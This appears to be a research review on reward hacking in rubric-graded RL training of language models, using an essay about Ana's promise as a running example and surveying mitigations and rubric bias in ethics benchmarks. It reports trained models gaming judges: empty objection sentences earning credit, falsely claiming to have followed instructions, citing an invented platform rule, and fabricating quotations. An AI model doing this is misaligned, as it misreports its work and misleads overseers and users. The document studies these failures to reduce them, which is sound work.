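Ana's rubric gives 3 points for stating the strongest objection and another 3 for answering it. Essay D only states a position, so it earned 5 of the 12 points and an advantage of −1.50. Suppose D also included the sentence "Some would object that nobody can wrong the dead." If the judge model awards the 3 points for stating the objection, D's reward rises from 0.42 to 0.67 and its advantage to −0.82, even though the case for its position is just as weak.

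That sentence at least states an objection. D could instead add "Some would object to this view, and their concerns deserve respect," which states none, and a lenient judge might still award the points.

In *MetaRubric* (2026), Fan and Yoon call this vacuous credit. It occurs when a judge credits a criterion even though the text completely omits the information or action that the criterion requires. For a rubric without negative points, the share of the reward that is vacuous is

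v = (w₁c₁e₁ + … + wₖcₖeₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

where w and c are the weights and the judge's verdicts, as before, and e is 1 if the required content is entirely missing. The formula covers only criteria that require specific content or an action. For D's empty sentence, v is 3/12, or 0.25, and subtracting it from 0.67 brings the reward back to 0.42.

In one of their medical examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The model's answer mentions only that guidelines differ between regions and gives no schedule, yet the judge gives it credit for asking where the patient lives.

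To find out how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 rollouts that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two ways. One edit removed everything that met the criterion and kept the generic statements, and the other did the reverse. Two judge models then scored the edited texts.

| Judge model | Still gave credit without the required content | Still gave credit without generic statements |
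|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A judge that depended on the required content would have scored close to zero in the middle column. Some of the edits may have left traces of that content, but this could hardly explain figures of 82% and 70%. When Fan and Yoon trained a model with each of these judges, the reward rose both times while a panel of three stronger judges found that the answers met less of the rubric.

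To fix this, they have the judge give three scores per criterion: whether the text satisfies it, whether the text contains the required content, and whether what the text says is supported. The reward for the criterion is the lowest of the three scores. D's empty sentence contains no objection, so it would get no reward even if the judge thought it satisfied the criterion.

MetaRubric also rewrites loose criteria during training, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". On a difficult set of medical conversations, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the full method scored 13.0 for accuracy, compared with 10.6 with ordinary GRPO. Removing the checks for content and support lowered the score by 1.2 points, about half of that gain. Each figure comes from a single training run.

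These checks should transfer fairly well to detecting whether an essay contains a reply to an objection. The judge model still has to assess whether the reply is good, which is much harder.

### When confidence earns more than caution

Other reward models penalize hedging. Fein and Lamparth's team put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. All five reward models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. A good reward model should rank direct correct answers first, then hedged correct ones, then hedged wrong ones, and direct wrong ones last. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

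*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) reports something similar for judge models scoring job interviews. Asked about feedback from teammates, one candidate answered "I try to take it constructively", and Llama-3.1-8B gave the answer a 1. The researchers suspect that the model treated the tentative wording as a sign of low confidence. The example is not very convincing, because the answer is vague and the model's explanation cited a lack of detail.

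Whether hedging raises the reward depends largely on what the reward measures. A criterion such as "states an objection" or "acknowledges uncertainty" adds points for a caveat, and a weighted sum subtracts nothing for the doubt the caveat casts on the rest of the essay. A reward based on an overall impression has no such criterion. If two texts are otherwise alike, the caveat mainly makes one of them sound less sure, and people or judges who mistake confidence for competence will mark it down. Rules against hedging, like those Moonshot used for Kimi K2, also discourage it.

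A reward with both features could teach a policy to do both. The policy might assert that Ana must keep the piano, add that some would disagree, and then ignore the disagreement.

A trainer should not want to remove all caveats, however. Some report real uncertainty, and others only protect the writer. Compare these two:

- "If he only wanted the piano to stay in the family, selling it to his sister may not break the promise."
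- "Every situation is different, and reasonable people may disagree."

The first identifies something that Ana doesn't know and explains how it affects the conclusion. The second would fit almost any essay on ethics, and nothing the writer could learn about the promise would make them take it back.

One of Fan and Yoon's techniques suggests a way to tell them apart. They pair each training prompt with a copy in which one relevant fact is different, so an answer has to respond to the facts to earn credit. If the copy of Ana's prompt said that her friend had wanted her alone to own the piano, the first caveat would no longer apply, while the second could stay word for word. This would catch empty caveats that a policy can paste into any essay, though not every empty caveat.

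Checking how much doubt an essay should express is harder. In the experiments by Fein and colleagues, a hedge was appropriate if the answer was wrong. For the essay about Ana's promise, a judge has to decide instead whether the reasons given justify the essay's confidence.

### Eloquence

To measure the effect of eloquence, researchers have to change a text's style while keeping its content fixed. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 600 research ideas from machine-learning conference papers. A language model wrote 15 versions of each idea. Some changed only the style, for example by making the text longer, more confident or more visionary. Others changed the substance by removing the idea's support, adding a logical flaw or adding useful detail. The rest combined weak substance with an impressive style, such as a flawed idea in confident language.

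The most telling test compared a plainly written strong idea with a weak idea in persuasive prose. Judge models scored each text separately, and a judge passed if the strong idea got the higher score. Four general-purpose judges passed 55.4% of the time on average, but they differed enormously:

| Judge model | Scored the plain, strong idea higher |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63% |
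| Qwen3.5-27B | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12% |

A tie counted as a failure, which may partly explain the low figures. Even so, a larger judge was not necessarily safer, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen did much better than the 27-billion-parameter one. Telling the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring hardly helped, raising the average to 57.1%.

Style also affected which ideas ranked highest. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas, rewriting them changed 4.6% of the top 5 and 15.9% of the top 30. Clarity scores changed most, which is reasonable, but feasibility scores came next, even though describing an experiment more confidently doesn't make it easier to run. Human annotators who checked 320 pairs of versions found that 93.1% had the same substance and 90.9% the same quality, so a small part of the effect may reflect real differences.

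Models can learn to cater to such preferences during training. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Rubric-ARM, the pairwise judge that uses model-written rubrics. The model's score on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers to difficult requests, rose by 9.1 points, but by only 2.5 points after an adjustment for style.

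The trained model had also learned to assert that its own answers were good. On a test of following precise instructions, 133 of its 541 answers ended with a summary or self-assessment, compared with 10 before training, and 56 of them explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions, compared with 1. Yet the share of prompts on which it met every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. A program can expose a false claim about a word limit by counting the words, but no program can check an essay's claim to have answered the strongest objection.

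Wang and colleagues' experiments show that a style-sensitive test can miss the damage from a planted bias. After a model learned to praise itself, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, the style-sensitive test, rose slightly from 10.3 to 10.5, while a model trained without the planted bias scored 8.5.

Invented authority is harder to isolate because it changes the content as well as the style. In the clearest example, a policy that Liu, Yu and colleagues trained won top scores by citing a platform rule it had made up. An essay could similarly cite an imaginary philosopher, or credit a real one with a view they never held.

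### From persuasive errors to persuasive philosophy

The worry that training makes errors more persuasive is older than rubric rewards. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers trained models on questions about long stories and on programming tasks. The models became better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at the tasks. The people had only 3 to 10 minutes to check each answer.

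The evidence for this is weaker than it seemed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the experiment cut the stories off so early that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model did not receive the stories, so it could reward answers only for sounding right, and being right earned the policy little extra reward. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this is why the policy invented quotations and facts.

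Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the story experiments with the full stories, a newer model and some smaller fixes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the gaming disappeared. When they left out the same information again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing information can't fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they still think optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

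This correction is only partly reassuring for philosophy. The researchers could fix the reading test by giving the reward model the story, which contained the answer. No such text exists for Ana's essay. A judge can still examine the argument, but it has no outside check on the conclusion.

Suppose an essay argues that a promise creates a bond between two people, that the bonds between friends outlast death, and that Ana's promise therefore still binds her. The argument sounds good, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because "bond" means an obligation in the first premise and affection in the second. No outside test exposes the mistake, so a judge has to compare the two uses of "bond" to catch it, and a graceful transition between the premises makes it easier to miss.

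## What reduces gaming, and by how much?

A trainer who suspects that a judge model misses faults like the shift in the meaning of "bond" can write sharper criteria, use several judges, change the criteria during training, control length, or let an outside judge decide when to stop training. Researchers have tested all of these, but on medical, science and finance questions, general requests and stories, so it is partly guesswork whether they would help with philosophical essays.

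### Criteria for the best texts

Training moves a policy towards the texts with the highest scores, so a scorer's mistakes about mediocre texts hardly matter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, make this precise. They rank the starting model's texts from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and assume, like Shapira and colleagues, that training multiplies a text's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). If the text that the scorer places at rank u has a true rank of q(u), the trained policy's chance of beating a random text from the starting model is

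win rate = ∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

With β at 0.1, 63% of the trained policy's texts come from the scorer's top tenth and less than 1% from its bottom half. The formula gives these win rates for a scorer that gets part of the order backwards:

| Scorer's mistake | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 90% | 99% |
| Reverses the worse half | 57% | 90% | 99% |
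| Reverses the better half | 56% | 60% | 51% |

The scorer that ranks the better half of responses in reverse order appears to work while the penalty for drifting from the original model is strong. As the penalty's weight, β, falls, nearly all the improvement disappears.

However, the argument assumes that a text's score depends only on its true quality, so it doesn't cover other kinds of mistakes, such as a judge adding 0.1 for a boast.

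Zhang and colleagues build their rubrics to separate excellent texts from merely good ones:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt.
2. A judge model uses the rubric to score a pool of texts, which come from models stronger than the policy.
3. GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring texts and adds or refines criteria to capture the differences.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with the new rubric.

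In one medical example, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Only one of the answers mentioned this imaging.

They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with these rubrics, and GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the same model.

| Rubric | General requests | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
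| Refined with one pair of good texts | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of excellent texts | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four pairs of excellent texts from varied models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

These gains are substantial, though GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup to rule out any mismatch between the two roles. On HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, the full method raised the score from 0.300 to 0.351.

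In longer runs, the refined rubrics delayed gaming but did not prevent it. They also remained poor at ranking strong texts. Their rankings matched GPT-4.1's on only 47.9% of pairs of strong texts, up from 40.3%, counting ties as errors. The main extra work is generating and comparing texts from strong models for every prompt.

Comparing two strong essays could help sharpen Ana's rubric, which gives 3 points for any answer to the objection. The new criterion might, for example, require the essay to explain whether death ends the friend's claim or only leaves nobody able to waive it. But an excellent essay that never mentions waiving would lose those points. The model also has to identify which difference makes one essay better, and a more elegant opening is easier to notice than a more careful inference.

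### Several judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on the medical and science questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*. With the rubrics fixed, the policy's HealthBench score ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 depending only on the judge, compared with 0.257 before training.

Their method, RaRE, combines two judges. Each rates a rollout from 1 to 5, and the trainer reads off the probability the judge gave to each possible rating. This yields an average rating E and a confidence c = 1/(1 + variance). The combined rating is

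(c₁E₁ + c₂E₂) / (c₁ + c₂)

Suppose one judge gives an essay a 4 with probability 1, while the other gives equal probability to a 2 and a 4. The second judge's average is 3 and its variance is 1, so its confidence is 0.5. The combined rating is 3.67, whereas a plain average would be 3.5.

RaRE also drops rollouts on which the judges disagree by more than a set limit, which was 1.2 points in the medical runs. A dropped rollout gets the average reward of the others in its group, so its advantage is zero.

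| Judges during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini + DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini + DeepSeek, plain average, disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek + GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek + GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence, disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

Plain averaging and confidence weighting without dropping both did worse than DeepSeek alone. GPT-4o mini was both a training judge and the grader for this test, but RaRE still came first when a model from another company regraded the answers. On hard science questions, RaRE's lead over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

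Judging one RaRE run cost $4.46, compared with $18.42 for GPT-4o as a single judge, which produced a worse policy. But the result is sensitive to the point limit. On a validation half of HealthBench, a limit of 1.2 points gave a score of 0.365, while a limit of 1.0 gave 0.235, which is probably worse than no training. It's unclear why such a small change would matter so much, so some of the differences may be noise between training runs.

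One of the dropped answers Liu and colleagues describe addressed whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to be no, but the policy wrote that overriding her refusal could be justified. GPT-4o mini rated the answer 4.99 and a DeepSeek judge rated it 1.96.

Liu and colleagues attribute such cases to GPT-4o mini applying rubrics too leniently. In four runs with these two judges, RaRE dropped about a quarter of the rollouts, and GPT-4o mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of the dropped rollouts. So most of this disagreement was about strictness rather than hard questions.

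With philosophical essays, more of the judges' disagreement would probably be about the argument. Suppose an essay claims that Ana's promise binds her because everyone alive benefits from a practice of keeping promises to the dead. One judge might find this original, while another marks it down for never explaining how the dead can be wronged. RaRE would drop the essay. That is better than penalizing it, but training would still make the best conventional essays in the group more likely, so the original argument would become relatively rarer.

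Dropping disputed texts therefore seems a bad default for philosophy. Liu and colleagues tried to learn from the dropped texts later in training, but failed. A trainer could instead send disputed essays to human readers, at least when few essays are disputed.

### Adding criteria one at a time

If the rubric is fixed, the policy has all of training to learn to exploit its weaknesses. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally. At step 350, for example, four criteria are active, and the first three have a weight of one sixth each.

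They chose 100 steps based on results from policies trained on single criteria. A policy's score on its own criterion kept rising, but the overall quality of its stories peaked at around step 100 and then fell.

The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model. It compares every pair of rollouts on one criterion at a time, and a rollout's reward for that criterion is the share of its comparisons that it wins. A single overall verdict on 13 equally weighted criteria would carry roughly 1/169 as much information about any one criterion as a separate verdict on it, at least when the texts are closely matched.

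The policy, based on Qwen3-4B, was still improving after 1,000 steps, while a policy trained on scores from a fixed rubric levelled off much earlier. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The annotators did not compare the trained model with one trained in a simpler way, but GPT-5.2 judged that comparison on a test called FictionBench. The table shows how often each trained model's stories beat the original's.

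| Reward | Fixed rubric | Criteria added over time |
|---|---|---|
| A score for each text | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Comparisons between texts | 69.6% | 73.9% |

On this test, most of the gain came from comparing texts, and only 4.3 points came from adding the criteria gradually. The order of the criteria mattered at least as much as adding them gradually. Motwani and colleagues had planned a sensible order, from following the prompt to originality, but three random orders scored between 73.9% and 81.0%.

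The pattern was reversed on HealthBench, where adding criteria over time produced most of the benefit and comparisons added little. Motwani and colleagues suggest that medical criteria are easier to check, so scores for single texts are already reliable. For philosophical essays, some criteria are fairly easy to check, such as whether an essay states an objection, but others are much harder, such as how well it answers that objection.

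The method relies on the judge recognising better texts than the policy usually writes. Motwani and colleagues show that the expected gain from letting a judge pick the better of two texts is

gain = μν

where μ is the average difference in quality between two texts and ν is how much better than chance the judge picks the better one, with larger differences counting for more. If pairs of essays differ by 0.2 on average and the judge is right 60% of the time regardless of the difference, the gain is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If eloquence misleads the judge so often that it is right only 45% of the time, the gain is −0.01, and training on its verdicts makes the essays worse. Changing the criteria doesn't fix that.

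The method is also expensive. With eight rollouts and all 13 criteria active, each prompt takes at least 364 comparisons.

### Rubric dropout and rewritten rubrics

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) varies the criteria in a much simpler way. At each training step, it leaves out a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three. All rollouts in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns nothing on steps where that criterion is left out.

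They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to separate test questions. These are its scores for the largest model:

| Training | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
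| Half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. It added 2 points late in the medical run and 7 late in the science run. Stopping the ordinary runs at their best point would have added 3 points in medicine and 17 in science.

Dropping a criterion does little if another one covers almost the same thing. With two duplicates and a dropout rate of 50%, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a group, which raised the late scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the 2.8 comes from the one setting they ran twice, and in the other pair of runs the grouped version scored 1.1 points lower. Two runs of ordinary dropout with the same settings differed by 3.1 points, more than many of the gains in the paper.

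Dropout needs no extra judging, so it is worth trying on long rubrics such as the medical ones, which averaged about 30 criteria. It makes less sense for Ana's rubric, whose four criteria depend on one another. If a step leaves out the criterion about answering the objection, an essay that states the objection and ignores it can get full marks. In the story experiments, Motwani and colleagues found that dropout helped on one test and hurt on another.

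Other systems rewrite the rubric as the policy changes:

- *DR Tulu* (2025) has a model compare the policy's current answers and write one to five new criteria that separate them, or none if the existing criteria are enough.
- *AMARIS* (2026) keeps one set of criteria permanently fixed and revises a second set.
- *RARE* (2026), which is unrelated to RaRE, trains models to write screenplays. A model sorts skills into those the policy has mastered, those still out of reach and those in between, and then rewrites the scoring levels around the last group.

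If a model writes the grading criteria for essays from the policy's own texts, it might detect a way of gaming the reward that nobody anticipated, but it could also misclassify a new argument as gaming.

### Length controls and direct penalties

To keep length from turning a good text's advantage negative, Weng and colleagues calculate advantages from quality alone and only then consider length:

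new advantage = A + λh

Here h is positive only for rollouts that already have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average such rollout. The strength λ falls when the better rollouts clearly differ in quality, so length matters most when they are nearly tied.

The four essays on Ana's promise, A to D, have advantages of 1.27, 0.35, −0.12 and −1.50 and lengths of 900, 600, 500 and 400 words. The two good essays, A and B, average 750 words, so only B, at 600 words, gets a bonus. A is not penalized for its length, and D gets no bonus, even though it is the shortest, because it is not one of the good essays.

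On instructions, dialogue and creative writing, this method cut length by about 32% and kept 98% to 102% of the improvement that training without length control produced. Two rival methods, including the one from Li and colleagues, kept 68% to 76%. Creative writing scores rose slightly. The lengths include the models' private reasoning, so it is unclear how much shorter the finished texts became.

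A simple length penalty can also reduce gaming. When Liu and colleagues added one to training with GPT-4o mini, answers shrank from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and the HealthBench score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. But that test cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, which hurt the longer ones.

Of these options, the method from Weng and colleagues seems the most suitable for essays, because a paragraph that answers an objection can't make an essay lose its positive advantage. But the method doesn't correct the judge, so if the judge rates a padded essay above a concise one, the padded essay can still get the larger advantage.

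Direct penalties work best on faults that are easy to recognise, like the opening praise that Huang and colleagues vetoed. A trainer could similarly penalise essays that claim to have answered every objection. A penalty for changing the meaning of a word halfway through an argument is just as easy to write, but it works only if the judge notices the change.

### Outside judges and early stopping

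Even occasional scores from an outside judge can show a trainer when to stop, which the training judge's scores usually can't. Yang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for periodic checks rather than for rewards because it costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini. In their medical run, Sonnet's score peaked at around step 240, while the training judge's score kept rising.

The estimates that stopping early would have saved 3 and 17 points are slightly too high, because they use the same scores to pick the best stopping point and to measure the gain. A trainer should choose the stopping point with one set of prompts and report the results on another. Stopping early also can't produce a better policy than the best one reached during training.

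For essays, an outside judge is useful only if it can recognise a good argument and does not share the training judge's weaknesses. The made-up platform rule fooled both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so adding a second judge is not always enough. The self-internalisation gap from Mahmoud and colleagues can't detect a bad rubric. The detection agent from Wang and colleagues might detect that every essay now ends with the same boast but miss a gradual loss of rigour.

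That is a good reason to have philosophers read essays from several stages of training without knowing which stage each came from, but it would take a lot of reading. Suppose the trained policy's win rate against the original model falls from 60% to 50% between two checkpoints. With 100 comparisons per checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is 7 percentage points, so the trainer could easily miss the fall. With 500 per checkpoint, the standard error is about 3 points and the fall would be fairly clear, but deciding between the two checkpoints would then take 1,000 expert comparisons, and more if the experts often disagree.

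## Do rubric criteria take sides on contested questions in philosophy and ethics?

Rubric criteria can take sides on contested questions, even when a judge model applies them perfectly. Most methods for reducing gaming are meant to make the reward follow the rubric more faithfully. If the rubric favours one answer to a contested question, training with a more accurate judge moves the policy towards that answer more reliably.

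A criterion can take a side by requiring a particular conclusion, by requiring a consideration that only some theories treat as relevant, or by having a weight that ranks one value above another. Here is an example of each for Ana's promise, with a more neutral rewrite.

| How it takes a side | Sample criterion | More neutral rewrite | What the rewrite still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires a conclusion | "Concludes that Ana must keep the piano" | "Reaches a conclusion that its reasons support" | An essay should reach a conclusion, and not argue that the case has no right answer |
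| Requires a consideration | "Explains how selling the piano would wrong her friend" | "Discusses whether anyone can wrong the dead" | The question matters, which someone who judges acts only by their effects on the living would deny |
| Ranks values by weight | "Considers what Ana owes her friend" (5 points), "Considers how badly she needs the money" (1 point) | 3 points for each | Both considerations deserve equal attention |

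None of the rewrites is completely neutral, but fewer people would dispute what they assume.

A rubric that only slightly favors one side can have a large effect on training. Suppose a criterion worth 1 of a rubric's 12 points requires the conclusion that Ana must keep the piano. If four essays are otherwise equally good and two reach each conclusion, GRPO gives the two that agree with the rubric an advantage of 1 and the other two an advantage of −1. Giving the criterion a smaller positive weight would leave these advantages the same, because GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation.

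By the formula from Shapira and colleagues, training could raise the share of essays that reach the required conclusion from 50% to 84% with β at 0.05, and to 98% with β at 0.02. This assumes that the conclusion is unrelated to everything else in the score.

### How MoReBench tries to stay neutral

The most careful attempt at neutral rubrics for ethics is probably *MoReBench*, a test of moral reasoning presented at ICLR in 2026. It has 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria, written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. In some scenarios a person asks an AI for advice, and in others the AI has to act. Each criterion has a weight, from −3 for a fault that makes a response actively harmful or invalidates its reasoning, to 3 for something every good response must have.

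The experts were instructed to write criteria that most good responses would meet, whatever their line of argument, and to avoid relying on any moral theory. A second expert then reviewed each rubric and could add missing criteria, split compound ones, change weights, and remove any criterion that assumed a claim many moral philosophers reject. The research team checked the result.

The instructions allowed some criteria to require a particular conclusion, mainly when the AI has to act or when all reasonable arguments lead to the same answer. Reviewers who found such a criterion had to consider what it might overlook. For example, if a rubric said that an AI should lie to save many sick children, the reviewer might add a criterion about the long-term value of people being able to trust AI.

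The judge model makes a fair number of mistakes. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive verdicts that are right with the share of met criteria it finds, is about 76%. The main results come from grading the models' thinking traces, the reasoning they write before answering.

MoReBench-Hard adjusts scores for length to offset the advantage of longer traces. The largest model came first in none of five model families without the adjustment, but in four of them with it.

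To test whether the rubrics favour one line of argument, experts wrote low-, medium- and high-quality arguments for each of 30 scenarios, plus an alternative high-quality argument. The two high-quality arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that opposite conclusions can score about equally.

This is encouraging, but the test could miss a lot of bias. If one rubric favours turning back and another favours pushing on, their biases can cancel in the average. The rubrics also had trouble separating medium-quality from high-quality arguments, so they may be too coarse to show a difference between two good arguments. The experts were told not to subscribe to any particular moral theory in the high-quality arguments, so the test reveals little about how the rubrics would treat an openly Kantian essay.

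### One rubric up close

In one scenario, a climbing team in the Himalayas has one last chance this season to collect valuable medical data, but Alex, its most reliable climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness. The leader must decide whether to push on or turn back.

The rubric treats the two options fairly evenly. By a rough count, it gives 10 points for mentioning reasons to turn back, such as the danger to the rest of the team, and 9 for reasons to push on, such as research that might save lives.

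The rubric is less even-handed between moral theories. Of its 45 positive points, 17 are for naming particular consequences, including lost grant funding and damaged reputations. No criterion covers what Alex wants or whether Alex has agreed to the risk, though many people who don't judge acts by their consequences alone would ask about that early on. The rubric also subtracts 3 points for a categorical claim that one option is universally correct, which might penalise someone who thinks it is always wrong to risk a teammate's life for data.

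All seven criteria labelled "logical process" in this rubric require the model to mention a particular consequence, and none test whether an inference holds. Scale AI reports, as one of the benchmark's main results, that thinking traces satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful outcomes but only 47.9% of those about logical process. It concludes that safety training has not produced sound reasoning. If other rubrics resemble this one, part of the gap may exist only because the models didn't mention the consequences an expert had in mind.

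### Five theories

A further 150 scenarios, called MoReBench-Theory, have rubrics tied to one of five ethical theories. The model receives a definition of the theory and has to reason within it.

| Theory | Roughly, the right act is one that | Models' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | follows a principle the agent could consistently want everyone to act on | 65.9% |
| Benthamite act utilitarianism | produces the most good overall | 64.8% |
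| Aristotelian virtue ethics | a person of good character would choose | 58.0% |
| Gauthierian contractarianism | follows rules that self-interested bargainers would accept | 56.7% |
| Scanlonian contractualism | follows principles nobody could reasonably reject | 41% to 72%, depending on the model |

The researchers suggest that Kantian and utilitarian reasoning may be more common in academic writing, or that current training methods may favour it. But each theory has its own rubrics, and the Kantian and utilitarian ones may be easier to satisfy.

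### From evaluation to training

MoReBench's developers used it only to evaluate models, but Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it to train them. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, they turned its rubrics into a reward between −1 and 1. To keep costs down, they trained a small judge with 1.7 billion parameters. It agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of verdicts for the ordinary scenarios, but on only 69% for those tied to a theory.

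Moral questions often have several defensible answers, so Feng and colleagues tested whether training on them requires a method that preserves variety. They compared methods such as GRPO with distribution matching, which trains a model to produce texts in proportion to their rewards. They expected distribution matching to do better, but it didn't. A related paper, *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, reports that GRPO-like methods matched or beat distribution matching across two model families.

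This doesn't show that variety is unimportant. The rubrics score one response at a time, so a policy that always reaches the same conclusion can score as well as one whose conclusions vary. To detect a loss of variety, a trainer would have to compare the policy's conclusions before and after training.

### When strength depends on what is settled

Even a criterion that covers only the strength of an argument can take a side. Cooper and colleagues ran into this problem when they rated critiques of philosophical texts. One text's thesis is that using IVF to select for a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. One critique of it relies on a person-affecting view, roughly that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for somebody. On this view the two acts differ, because deafening a newborn is worse for that child, while the selected child would otherwise never have existed.

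Taken on its own, the critique is fairly strong, because many people find person-affecting views intuitive. But these views face serious objections. They have some counterintuitive implications, and a person who follows them may accept a series of deals that together guarantee a loss. A rater who thinks these objections refute person-affecting views will give the critique a lower score. Cooper and colleagues tried to balance rating a critique on its own against rating it in light of such objections, and did not always agree on the right balance.

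A rubric writer faces the same choice. "Explains why the selected child is not harmed" favours the critique, while "Recognises that person-affecting views fail" favours the original text. A more neutral criterion would be whether the critique answers the best-known objections to person-affecting views. That still puts the burden of proof on one side, unless the rubric also requires opponents of those views to answer the best-known objections to their own. Cooper and colleagues think more context would help. If the original text already discusses person-affecting views, it is much clearer what the critique has to add.

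Context doesn't always let raters avoid taking sides. If a text depends on the claim that God exists, and a critique simply denies it, rating the critique's correctness requires a position on whether God exists. Cooper and colleagues found that such cases caused much less disagreement than differences in how raters interpreted the texts. After discussion, raters with opposite views about one critique's conclusion largely agreed on the critique's strength. This is some evidence that raters can judge arguments separately from conclusions, though Cooper and colleagues note that other raters might have disagreed more.

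### What model-written rubrics may inherit

When a model writes the rubric, the criteria it includes may depend on how it represents philosophers' views. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) compared seven models with 277 professional philosophers on 100 questions from PhilPapers, a large survey of philosophers' views. Each model answered as a particular philosopher, using a profile with details such as their specialism and where they took their PhD.

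The philosophers' answers to a typical question had 1.4 to 2.4 times the variance of the models' answers. On 10 of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for every philosopher it answered for. The models also exaggerated the differences between specialists and others:

- In the full survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. The models put the gap at 69 points on average.
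- Four models predicted that philosophers of biology would favour a biological account of personal identity much more often than others, by about 43 points. The full survey found no significant difference.

Much of this could result from the experiment's design. The models always gave their most probable answer, and a short profile reveals little about a person's views. If 60% of specialists and 35% of other philosophers accept a claim, the best guess is that any given specialist accepts it and any other philosopher rejects it. Even a model with accurate percentages would then give the same answer for everyone within each group, and the gap between the groups would be 100 percentage points instead of 25. The prediction about philosophers of biology is harder to explain this way.

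Fine-tuning one of the models on answers from an earlier survey made the relationships between its answers more realistic, but it also made the answers less varied, and on 15 questions they were the same for everyone.

Shi and Haupt did not test rubrics, but a model that writes one rubric per prompt is also giving something like its best guess. The model might require every essay on practical reason to discuss Aristotle's view because it predicts that a specialist would want this. Even if the model can report that specialists disagree, the rubric may not show it.

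### Rubrics that name their theory

One response is to state openly which side a rubric takes. A grader using a utilitarian rubric judges the quality of an essay's utilitarian reasoning, without judging whether utilitarianism is true. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar of 69 papers on testing models' moral competence, calls for collecting examples of good reasoning under a range of sensible moral theories. A model could learn to recognise such reasoning and then help train other models.

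*MoralReason* trains a model with GRPO, rewarding it for making the decision a particular moral theory favours and for reasoning in that theory's terms. On new scenarios, the model's alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. So models can learn to make the decisions a theory favours, but this score doesn't show whether their arguments improved.

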